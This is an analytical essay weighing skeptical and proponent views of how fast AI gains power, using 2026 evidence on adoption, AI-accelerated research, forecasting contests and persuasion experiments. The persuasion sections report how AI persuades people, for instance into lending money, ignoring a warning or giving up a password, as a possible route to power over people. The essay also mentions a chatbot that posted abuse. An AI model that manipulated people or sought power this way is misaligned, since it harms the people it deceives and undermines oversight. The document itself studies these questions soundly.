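Narayanan and Kapoor explain AI's modest effects differently, and their explanation gives skeptics their own reason to discount proponents' evidence. In their guide to the essay "AI as Normal Technology", they distinguish deployment, which makes a capability available to people, from diffusion, in which people change how they work. Deployment can take a day, but diffusion can take much longer. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users were using them on any given day.

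Some skeptics argue that better AI often speeds up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made fast, while regulation and other outside constraints still slow the rest. Air traffic control still runs on mid-20th-century technology, even though the harm from the delay is obvious. In competitive fields such as law, both sides may use the time they save to produce more work for each other. These skeptics would expect a year of famous proofs to have modest economic effects, so they deny that a breakthrough should count against their view.

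Proponents can say the same of their own explanation, because a world with brilliant but unreliable assistants would look much the same. The events of 2026 are therefore about equally likely under either explanation. Both sides had in any case agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI.

Kokotajlo's 2021 essay on what 2026 would look like gives Narayanan and Kapoor some independent support. They call its predictions about the technology "eerily accurate" but say it got even the general direction of the social effects wrong, which Kokotajlo conceded in a podcast. He foresaw roughly how capable AI would become but could not work out what it would do to society. That undermines confident predictions of either rapid takeover or slow effects.

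### The most aggressive adopters

Narayanan and Kapoor based part of their case on about fifty uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit another crime. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. They concluded that safety concerns slow the adoption of AI wherever mistakes are serious.

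Alexander and his colleagues reply, in the AI Futures Project essay, that this evidence comes from the most conservative users, while the most aggressive ones will determine the pace of adoption. In 2025, the owners of a large social network released an untested update to its chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. Neither the company nor the chatbot's users waited decades for a safety record. The company restored the chatbot after a brief withdrawal, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

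They also think people can adopt general-purpose AI without their institutions' involvement. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it can use a sepsis tool, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into a chatbot. They cite a study in which 76 percent of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 percent in a year. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer an American Medical Association survey, in which only about 12 percent of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023. The questions differ enough that both findings could be right. For example, a doctor who looks up a drug interaction once has used AI clinically without changing how the hospital runs.

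The general point about aggressive adopters is sound. Average use matters for productivity across the economy, but a few organizations, such as armies, can gain power from AI without wide adoption elsewhere. Alexander and his colleagues note that the Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies in mid-2025, more than a year earlier than in their scenario. In a survey they cite, 51 percent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. The contracts show that the military wants to use AI, but they don't show that AI has made it stronger. Similarly, officials who use a chatbot every day could be using it only to draft emails.

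### Inside the AI companies

AI companies offer a better test, because they face few of the barriers that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. If AI has only modest effects even at these companies, slow diffusion cannot be the main reason. Either the agents are still too limited, or something else, such as a shortage of computing power, is slowing the work.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents produced more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers worked. OpenAI did not expect overall progress to speed up as much as measures like this suggest. People still set the research priorities, judged which results to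 pursue and decided whether to release a system.

AI may be about doubling the pace of overall progress at Anthropic. The evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

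In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the twofold figure as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion in capability will follow. The figure rules out the view that extra research labor achieves almost nothing without extra computing power, but a shortage of computing power could still arise later.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that Kapoor and Narayanan also cite, shows why. If AI makes a share f of the work s times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

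1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If f is one half and s is 100, the overall speed-up is 1.98. A twofold speed-up could therefore mean that AI has made half the work a hundred times faster and can add almost nothing more until it can do the other half. It could also mean that AI has made all the work twice as fast and could still speed it up much further. The first case would favor the skeptics and the second the proponents, but the published evidence does not show which is correct.

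Even so, the companies' experience weakens both discounts a little. The speed-up at Anthropic suggests that agents already matter where the barriers to adoption are low, so the objection that AI systems are not yet agents is becoming weaker. But agents struggle with judgment and with short, messy jobs even at the companies that know them best, which suggests that slow diffusion explains only part of AI's modest effects elsewhere.

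### What would end each discount

Proponents should say in advance how agentic a system must be before its failure to gain power counts against them. If power grew gradually with competence at long tasks, some sign of it should have appeared by now, because METR's estimate of the length of tasks AI can complete grew about 27-fold in twenty months. The modest number of layoffs attributed to AI is only weak evidence against gradual growth, because companies can rely heavily on AI without dismissing anyone. Proponents who instead expect a threshold need to say roughly where it lies.

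A fair threshold for counting AI systems as agents might be that they can complete most month-long, loosely defined projects in ordinary companies without help. If such systems were widely used for several years, with their own budgets and accounts, and neither they nor the companies that built them gained unusual influence, proponents could no longer explain this by saying that the systems were not yet agents. They could say that owners had restricted the systems too tightly, but they would then be conceding Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people can stop capability from turning into power.

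Proponents could also reply that the agents still lacked drive, or were not yet much more intelligent than people. The second reply is consistent with their argument, which was always about much greater intelligence. But if they discount the evidence from weaker systems until strong AGI arrives, the danger may already have begun by the time they accept any evidence, so skeptics cannot be expected to wait until then to draw conclusions.

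The skeptics' discount is harder to test, because Narayanan and Kapoor set no date by which slow effects should have sped up. They expect 2027 to look much like 2025, but decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They also call their view "as much a prescription as a prediction", so if AI transformed society in three years, they could say that people had failed to use the controls the two had recommended.

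Narayanan and Kapoor make a claim that events could refute, which is that an AI system cannot overcome the outside limits on its power by improving its own design. If an AI company automated its research and gained decisive military or economic power within a year or two, while most businesses still barely used AI, that would refute the claim in the way Alexander expects. Rising adoption figures would not refute it, since Narayanan and Kapoor would reasonably ask how many hours people spend using AI and what for.

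A less dramatic test would measure the delay between capability and effect. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that tests AI agents, into a system that warns when agents become capable enough to transform a particular field. They accept that crossing such a threshold would put much more pressure on their claims about outside barriers. Researchers could then time how long each field takes to change. If medicine, law and government reorganized within two or three years of the threshold, the diffusion discount would have proved wrong, whereas a delay of decades would justify it. Software engineering already seems to be changing quickly, but it is also the field in which AI developers use their own products.

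Such a test could take many years. Narayanan and Kapoor also made two predictions that do not depend on diffusion, about whether AI can clearly outperform trained people at forecasting world events and at persuading others to act against their own interests.

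## Forecasting world events, a test both sides accepted

In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They thought this was particularly true if the humans worked in teams, and especially if the teams had simple automated tools. They predicted the same about persuasion. Events could refute the forecasting prediction within a few years of the essay.

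Forecasting avoids two of the main reasons for discounting evidence. It isn't a closed world, since no simulator can reproduce next year's elections and people may act unexpectedly. Slow adoption can't explain a poor result either, because an AI system can make forecasts without a hospital or office having to reorganize around it.

### Irreducible error and human tools

Narayanan and Kapoor based their prediction on irreducible error, the error that even the best possible forecaster would make because the available data don't fully determine the outcome. They think this error is large in forecasting and that trained people already come close to this limit, leaving little room for improvement.

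In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they later explained that the limit can change. Better polls make elections easier to forecast, and so does training in how to use them. But they don't think huge amounts of calculation help in forecasting the way they do in chess. In their view, a well-trained team with fairly simple software can get almost as much out of the data as anyone could.

Because they think human ability depends more on tools than on biology, they count skill with polls, statistics and computers as part of it. AI is one of the tools, so better AI should improve human forecasts as well as machine forecasts.

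Alexander and his colleagues see no reason to place such limits at the human level. In the AI Futures Project essay, they doubt that there is a single human level. The best forecaster in a village of 100 people will lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. Forecasting methods also improve. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying forecasters around 1985 and eventually identified "superforecasters", people with a proven record of unusually accurate forecasts of world events. Around 2015, the forecasting platform Metaculus developed better ways to combine many people's predictions. Alexander and his colleagues suspect that someone writing in 1980 would have put the limit at the level of professional pundits, and someone writing in 2010 at the level of individual superforecasters.

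Narayanan and Kapoor can accept nearly all of this history, because people made each of those advances with better methods and tools. The two sides still disagree about whether AI can do something with the data that a good team with ordinary software cannot. Alexander and his colleagues concede that forecasting may not have much room left to improve. They think Narayanan and Kapoor chose their example well, since forecasting is more plausibly near its limit than, for instance, energy generation.

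In July 2026, Alexander returned to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He called it "a great test case" because he had thought about it longer than any of their other predictions and had found no decisive refutation. If AI matched the best human forecasters and then stopped improving, he thought, there might be something special about that level, and Narayanan and Kapoor might also be right about persuasion and research, at least in the near term. If AI kept improving at forecasting until it was far better than the best humans, he thought people should worry that it would do the same at other skills. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two.

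### How the Brier score works

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a candidate an 80 percent chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the candidate wins and 0.8² = 0.64 if the candidate loses. Answering 50 percent always scores 0.25.

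The Brier score also makes irreducible error precise. Suppose an event has a chance p of happening, given all the available data, and a forecaster gives it a probability q. The forecaster's average score is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the forecaster's error, which is zero when q equals p. The second term is the irreducible error, which no amount of intelligence can remove without better data.

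If p is 70 percent, a perfect forecaster says 70 percent and averages 0.21. Someone who says 60 percent averages 0.22, only 0.01 worse. On any single question, the perfect forecaster scores 0.09 or 0.49 depending on the outcome, so luck can easily hide a difference that small. The two forecasters would need to answer more than 300 such questions before the better one's lead was typically twice its standard error.

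The test is hard to pass because, near the limit, even a forecaster who is much closer to the true probabilities gains only a small lead, which takes a long time to detect. A statistical tie could therefore mean that AI and people are both close to the limit, or that one is much better but the contest was too short to show it.

### ForecastBench and the superforecasters of 2024

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a test of AI forecasting. Each round has 500 questions about events that haven't happened yet, so an AI system can't have seen the answers in training. Half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are dataset questions, which a program generates from records such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts.

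The humans in the comparison are 39 superforecasters, who each made one set of forecasts on July 21, 2024 (Dominus, 2026, *The Copier Line*). By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had been settled. Today's AI systems answer different questions, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters scored 0.0830 and the market scored 0.1003 on the same questions, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. The institute then converts scores to an index on which, according to Epoch AI, 100 percent is perfect and 50 percent is an uninformed guess.

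In January 2026, the superforecasters still led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points overall. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, calculated that this gap equaled about a year of AI progress. They extrapolated that AI would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 percent interval from January 2026 to November 2027. They expected it to catch up on dataset questions in June and on market questions in August.

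AI matched the superforecasters slightly ahead of schedule. It did so on dataset questions in May, and in July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported the overall result. The best system came from the company Cassi AI. If it were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, a gap as large as the one observed would appear by chance about 41 percent of the time. The equivalent figures for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were 14 to 16 percent, so they were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. On market questions, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters, which no AI had done before. The institute considers market questions a better test of judgment because dataset questions mostly reward looking up figures and working out how often something has happened.

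The institute warned that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts gets less reliable over time, that the rankings could change as more questions are settled, and that the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also announced a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Alexander was still citing the July result in mid-November, so the 2024 baseline remains the main one for now.

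In a survey the institute published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. But according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many superforecasters doubted that beating it would mean much. One pointed out that with so many AI systems entering, some system would eventually beat the humans by luck.

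### Humans against bots on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which people and AI systems answer the same questions during the same period. In its spring 2026 contest, ten of its Pro forecasters, who are among the most accurate on the site, answered 99 of the questions given to 173 bots. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It then combined the ten Pros' forecasts, usually by taking the median, and did the same for the ten bots that had done best on a separate set of questions.

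A negative score in the table means the Pros were more accurate, and zero means a tie. Metaculus uses its own scoring rule, so these are not Brier scores.

| Contest | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Clear win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
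| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1. The bots closed almost all of their gap with the Pros within a year. Individual Pros still look slightly better than individual bots. In the summer, four Pros beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

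The last two results could be the start of the plateau that Narayanan and Kapoor predict, but the contests are too small to establish this. Alexander cites a trend in which AI models gain about 0.9 points a month on a related Metaculus scale, or 3.6 points over four months. Wilson's figures imply a margin of error of roughly six points either way for the summer score, so that score is compatible both with no progress and with progress at the old rate.

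Metaculus also holds a seasonal Cup of about fifty questions that is open to everyone. People took the top two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In early July, Metaculus users gave bots a 15 percent chance of winning the summer Cup. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) recorded that on August 20 a bot called Laertes was in first place and bots held five of the top ten spots. In September, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that an AI had won the Cup for the first time.

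A Cup win is weaker evidence than the contests against the Pros, because luck has a large effect over fifty questions. The Preseen bot that came third in the spring was 40th partway through the summer, and only two of the people in the spring's top ten were there again. According to Metaculus, the fall Cup runs until January 1, 2027.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, published a reply to the ForecastBench result in July. In Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, it made four main objections:

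- The human forecasts date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving.
- The superforecasters worked largely alone, though discussion and frequent updating are essential to how they normally forecast.
- Many of the questions are about matters such as sports and temperature records, which decision makers seldom ask about.
- The AI systems may partly be copying the market prices that the institute shows them.

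The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but its objections need a reply on their merits. It would also be unfair to accuse skeptics of inventing them after AI caught up, since only the objection about copying is new. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 prediction already specified teams and geopolitical events. It did not mention an out-of-date baseline, but they had explained by September 2025 that human ability changes as tools improve, so forecasts from 2024 could not have settled their prediction.

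The objection about old forecasts doesn't apply to the Metaculus contests, because the Pros make new forecasts each season. In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus for the Pros' large lead over AI, but that lead had nearly disappeared in both 2026 contests.

The objection about teams is only partly right. A commenter on Forecasting Research Institute's *how well can large language models predict the future* made the opposite complaint, that the institute compares a single AI system with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member's. Many AI entries combine several models, which makes the comparison more even. But a median isn't a team in Good Judgment's sense, since the forecasters don't discuss the questions or change their minds. The company cites randomized trials in which teams consistently outperformed individuals.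 Metaculus also builds its teams by combining individual forecasts, so neither contest shows how AI compares with people who work together.

The choice of questions matters most for Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction was about geopolitical events. Both headline results come from mixtures of subjects, so they don't directly test it. ForecastBench's market questions include whether Lionel Messi will score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo, and Metaculus mixes elections and geopolitics with subjects such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. In the spring, the bots did better than the Pros on questions with numerical answers and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, the usual forms for a question about an election or a war. Metaculus warns against relying on such small samples.

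### Are the AI systems copying the market?

ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. The forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, which suggests that it contributed very little of its own.

Dominus tested how widespread this problem is. An entrant that submitted the market price unchanged would have scored 70.9 on the index for market questions. About three quarters of the leaderboard entries (204 of 273) scored no higher. The institute also runs its own basic models with and without the price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always answering 50 percent.

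Cassi's system is one of the exceptions. It scored 76.6, and the superforecasters scored 75.6. The superforecasters also saw market prices, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Copying market prices therefore can't easily explain why Cassi's system caught up with them, because both had that help and improved on it by a similar amount. Dominus urges caution about both, because none of 527 entries beat the market by enough to rule out luck after adjusting for the number of entries tested.

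The design of Cassi's system makes it hard to say how much of its skill is its own. It breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and combines forecasts from several models. According to Bastani and colleagues, it then compares the result with the market price and has a model review the forecast if the two are far apart. That last step improved an earlier version's Brier score by nearly 0.01. People set much of that price, so the system's accuracy depends partly on human forecasters. If people stopped betting because they couldn't compete with machines, the price would reflect only other machines' forecasts.

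Good Judgment also describes a Financial Times test that compared an AI system with markets and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market, and its written explanations showed that it relied heavily on market prices. The superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 rate cut, they put its probability at 100 percent, while the market's estimate was in the low 90s and the AI's was at times below 90.

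That example is weak evidence, because the Brier scores for the three forecasts differ by only about 0.01, and the superforecasters would have scored 1, the worst possible, if the central bank had left rates unchanged. Their consistent record on these decisions is better evidence. It suggests that the market price still contained reducible error, and that skilled people could find information or reasoning that the AI had missed.

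### How close is anyone to the limit?

The ForecastBench data give some idea of how irreducible error, which nobody can observe directly, changes with information. Over more than 3,000 questions, market prices from the day forecasts were due had an average Brier score of 0.0767, compared with 0.0843 for prices ten days older. Ten days of news therefore reduced the market's error by about 0.008. On different sets of questions, the superforecasters beat the newer price by about 0.017 and Cassi's system beat it by 0.022. If these leads are real, the market's error was well above the irreducible level, and some forecasters gained more from careful thought and research than the market gained from ten days of news.

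Cassi's system and the superforecasters differ by only about 0.005, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's idea that good forecasters all perform close to a limit. But the difference could also be this small because one is overtaking the other. Half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100 percent, so many of them leave little to predict, and a large advantage on the harder questions would barely affect the average.

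De Neufville, a forecaster who has been working with Preseen, gives reasons to expect further improvement. In 2025, he wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He changed his mind in August 2026, partly because AI had begun to solve open problems in mathematics. Preseen's system has read Ethiopian election results in Amharic and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. De Neufville says AI can do in half an hour the research and analysis that would take him a week, so it can calculate explicitly where people use judgment to save time. He also lists faults that developers may be able to fix, such as trouble reading some web pages and occasional overconfidence.

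This directly challenges the idea that large amounts of computation don't help much with forecasting. If some of the error that looks irreducible is there only because people don't have time to read everything, an AI that can read everything should forecast more accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that people can use AI to read everything too, and de Neufville agrees that the best human forecasters already use it for research.

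That answer could make the prediction impossible to disprove. A team with full access to the best AI forecaster could copy its answers and never do worse, so if such a team counts as human, AI can't meaningfully outperform humans. The original wording avoids this by allowing only "simple automated tools". A search engine or a program that averages forecasts would be fair, but an AI system that makes the forecast itself would not. It would also be useful to compare an AI system alone with the same system under expert supervision. If the experts no longer improved the forecasts, it would be strange to credit the result to human mastery of tools.

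### A tie fits both views

In November 2026, Alexander wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "equal or beat" the best humans on traditional questions. The evidence clearly supports only a tie, which does little to show which side is right. An AI that will eventually far surpass people has to match them first, and Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to stop somewhere near this point. The speed of the improvement does favor the people who extrapolated it.

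The next two years should be more informative, and a clear AI lead by mid-2028 would be stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the probability of a clear lead is 50 percent if proponents are right about how far AI can exceed people in general, and 10 percent if skeptics are right. A clear lead would then have a likelihood ratio of 5 to 1 in the proponents' favor, while the absence of one would have a ratio of 1.8 to 1 in the skeptics' favor. The probability is only 50 percent on the proponents' view because they already accept that forecasting might be close to its limit.

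Even if election forecasts have little room for improvement, drug design or cyberattack planning might have more, so Alexander was generous in July when he suggested that a plateau in forecasting might vindicate Narayanan and Kapoor about persuasion and research as well. A clear AI lead would be harder for Narayanan and Kapoor to dismiss, because they chose forecasting as a task where they expected no such lead. But they haven't said how large a lead would be "meaningful", and if human forecasters are already near the limit of accuracy, even a nearly perfect forecaster might lead by only a few hundredths of a Brier point.

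### Turning $35 into $2 million

Even a much better forecaster would not necessarily have much power. Alexander met the founder of an AI forecasting company whose system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on future events. Alexander asked whether the founder could multiply the money by a similar factor in the next seven months, which would have produced more than $100 billion. The founder said no, because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi and the system had already taken it. Other people with similar systems were starting to compete for what was left.

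A bettor can win only what other people are willing to bet. A large bet also moves the price toward the bettor's forecast, which removes the opportunity to profit. The system therefore earned millions of dollars from a small stake but very little more once the stake was large, even though it was no less skilled. This is a clear example of returns that fall as an agent gains resources.

The profits probably didn't depend on being more accurate than the best humans, either. Alexander points out that a good human forecaster might need several hours to find a mispriced market and several more to plan a bet, and could then bet only a few thousand dollars before the price changed. An AI can do this for hundreds of markets a week. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is about accuracy, so it could prove right even if AI systems took nearly all the money that skilled people make on prediction markets.

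Proponents can reply that Kalshi is far smaller than the stock market. Another founder told Alexander that his company's AI was beating the stock market by 25 percent, though Alexander allowed that this could be luck. A larger market would allow much larger profits, perhaps enough to matter for Yudkowsky's question about why a very fast mind couldn't make a fortune in stocks. But competitors with similar systems would still reduce each system's advantage, and in both cases the money went to the AI's owners.

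Accurate forecasts could also bring influence, if people acted on them. For about $8, a forecasting AI from the company FutureSearch spent five minutes estimating the chance that the US would halve its rate of respiratory infections by 2040. Its estimate was 7 percent, compared with 8.8 percent from Preseen's system and 5 to 10 percent from a human superforecaster. Hiring a team of superforecasters can cost tens of thousands of dollars and take weeks. Alexander expects businesses and political campaigns to consult AI forecasters before making important decisions.

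Alexander also found that people can easily ignore these systems. He asked both how likely the US and China were to agree to a treaty to slow down AI, a cause his movement had spent much of its money and energy on. Their estimates were 1 percent and 2.2 percent. He decided that the question was probably too unusual for them to answer well, and admitted that he had rejected their advice the first time it seriously challenged his views.

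An AI forecaster would have trouble steering its users through its answers to ordinary questions, because people could compare those answers with what happened. Steering would be easier with conditional questions, such as how an election victory for one party would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Only one party wins, so nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. Alexander calls conditional questions the next challenge for AI forecasting, and they are also the ones decision makers most need answered.

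## Experiments on AI persuasion

Persuasion is the most direct route from intelligence to power over people. An AI system that can talk someone into lending it money or ignoring a warning needs no resources of its own to start with, which would answer the skeptics' question about how an AI would first get resources from people. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 prediction therefore covered both forecasting and persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Alexander and his colleagues replied in the AI Futures Project essay that someone who had seen only their native village could not have predicted Steve Jobs or Ronald Reagan.

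In most experiments on persuasion, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talk to a person or an AI that argues for it, and then rate their agreement again. A control group talks about something unrelated, and the effect is the difference in points between the groups.

### From single messages to a paid quiz

AI had no clear advantage over human writers in the first large comparisons. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested short messages from 24 language models on 25,982 Americans. A model of average size moved opinions by about 6 points, and no model's messages were significantly more persuasive than those written by human researchers.

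Results were somewhat different in conversation. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), 820 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, their odds of moving toward its view were 82 percent higher than with human opponents. An increase of that size would raise an even chance to about 65 percent. Without the information, the odds were 21 percent higher, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Later and much larger experiments found that personal information added less than half a point on average, so it probably was not the main source of AI's advantage. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) describes conflicting results from this period, including studies in which AI did worse than people.

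*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment that paid people for correct answers in a ten-question quiz, so anyone persuaded of a wrong answer earned less. A human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others, and the human persuaders earned a bonus when they succeeded. People who took the quiz alone got 70 percent right. Accuracy fell to 62 percent when humans argued for wrong answers and to 55 percent when Claude did, about twice the drop.

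It seems wrong to exclude the result just because the quiz takers thought the wrong answers were right and so did not knowingly give up money. Victims of fraud also think they are acting in their own interest. A better objection is that the human persuaders were ordinary online workers, while Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction was about trained people.

### World champions against a fast typist

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI against much stronger opponents. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions on British policy by 8.3 points, while AI moved opinions by about 13. Professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, moved opinions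 by 6.9 points. The figure was 7.2 for the best performers from a tournament of 1,154 ordinary people and 4.7 for people chosen at random. No individual's estimated effect was higher than AI's average.

Forty-three of the debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's mind, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Their persuasive effect rose to 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

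The debaters' replies were 54 words long and took about 95 seconds each to write. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well across human and AI persuaders. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

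This result is awkward for both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected forecasting and persuasion to differ from chess, where rapid computation gives machines a decisive advantage, but it gave AI the same kind of advantage in persuasion by text. At human speed, however, frontier AI was only about as persuasive as the best-prepared humans, which does not suggest that it understands people more deeply than they do. Proponents can reply that an AI in a real contest would have no reason to slow down, and that speed is part of what they mean by greater intelligence.

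Humans might also narrow the gap with very simple help. The researchers disabled copying and pasting so that nobody could use AI-generated text, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A team with a searchable file of prepared paragraphs could send far more claims per minute, and the file would fit the "simple automated tools" that Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction allowed.

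### Does the curve flatten?

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring a curve of returns to intelligence. In the study, 19 models argued about 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The computing power used to train the models varied more than ten-thousandfold.

On average, each tenfold increase in computing power added 1.59 points of persuasion, so each extra point takes much more computing power than the last. The gains show no sign of stopping altogether, but another 16 points at this rate would take ten billion times as much computing power. Among the models that AI companies had trained for public use, each tenfold increase added only 0.32 points, and the data were compatible with no gain at all.

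Computing power is only a rough measure of intelligence, however, and other kinds of training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Using a separate model trained to pick the most persuasive of several possible replies raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. So a system can become much more persuasive without becoming much more capable in general. That supports the skeptics' view of returns to intelligence, although it does little to reduce concern about persuasive AI.

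The debaters' experiment suggests a second reason for the curve to flatten. The unrestricted AI made about three times as many claims as the slowed one and was 4.2 points more persuasive, or roughly 2.6 points for each doubling in claims. At that rate, another 8 points would take three more doublings, to nearly 300 claims. If the AI used its usual number of words per claim, its partner would have to read about 15,000 words in 15 minutes. The calculation is crude because slowing the AI changed more than its number of claims, but people's reading speed must limit how much an AI can gain by making more claims.

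People have read too much into flat persuasion curves before. The 2024 experiment on single messages found that the largest models were barely more persuasive than much smaller ones, and Hackenburg and colleagues inferred that persuasiveness would soon reach a ceiling. They were right to limit that conclusion to static messages. A year later, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than a message it had written. Proponents can fairly argue that the present curve may likewise describe short text conversations more than persuasion in general.

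### Petitions, pennies and the skeptics' discount

Skeptics can discount most of these results because a paid volunteer loses nothing by moving a slider a few points. Two experiments from 2026 partly address this objection.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions. Signing meant going to another website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive emails. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Instructing the AI to give plenty of information changed opinions the most but was the least effective at getting people to sign. Across models and strategies, effects on opinions did not correlate with effects on signing.

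If that is right, the curve for opinions may be a poor guide to actions. But the second study compared only eight strategies, whose effects on signing ranged from 16 to 24 points. Such a narrow range could make a real correlation hard to detect, as it can in the data on IQ and income. The effect on signing was also concentrated among people who already supported the cause, and getting supporters to act is quite different from turning people against their own interests.

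The debaters' study also measured donations to charity. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for that charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by 21 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people from the donation study received another £1 about four and a half months later, having talked to an AI or human persuader did not increase how much they gave. This decay would matter a great deal to someone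 trying to win an election next year, but much less to an AI that needed to persuade someone only once, such as to get a password.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested a larger sum without asking anyone to persuade. People decided how to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Those who had talked to ChatGPT gave the charity £26 on average, those who had talked to another person gave £28, and those who had talked to nobody gave £30. These differences were small enough to be due to chance, yet people rated the AI's advice as much more convincing than the human advice. The AI affirmed what people already planned to do in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers. An AI that people trust apparently has little influence on their decisions if it isn't trying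 to change them.

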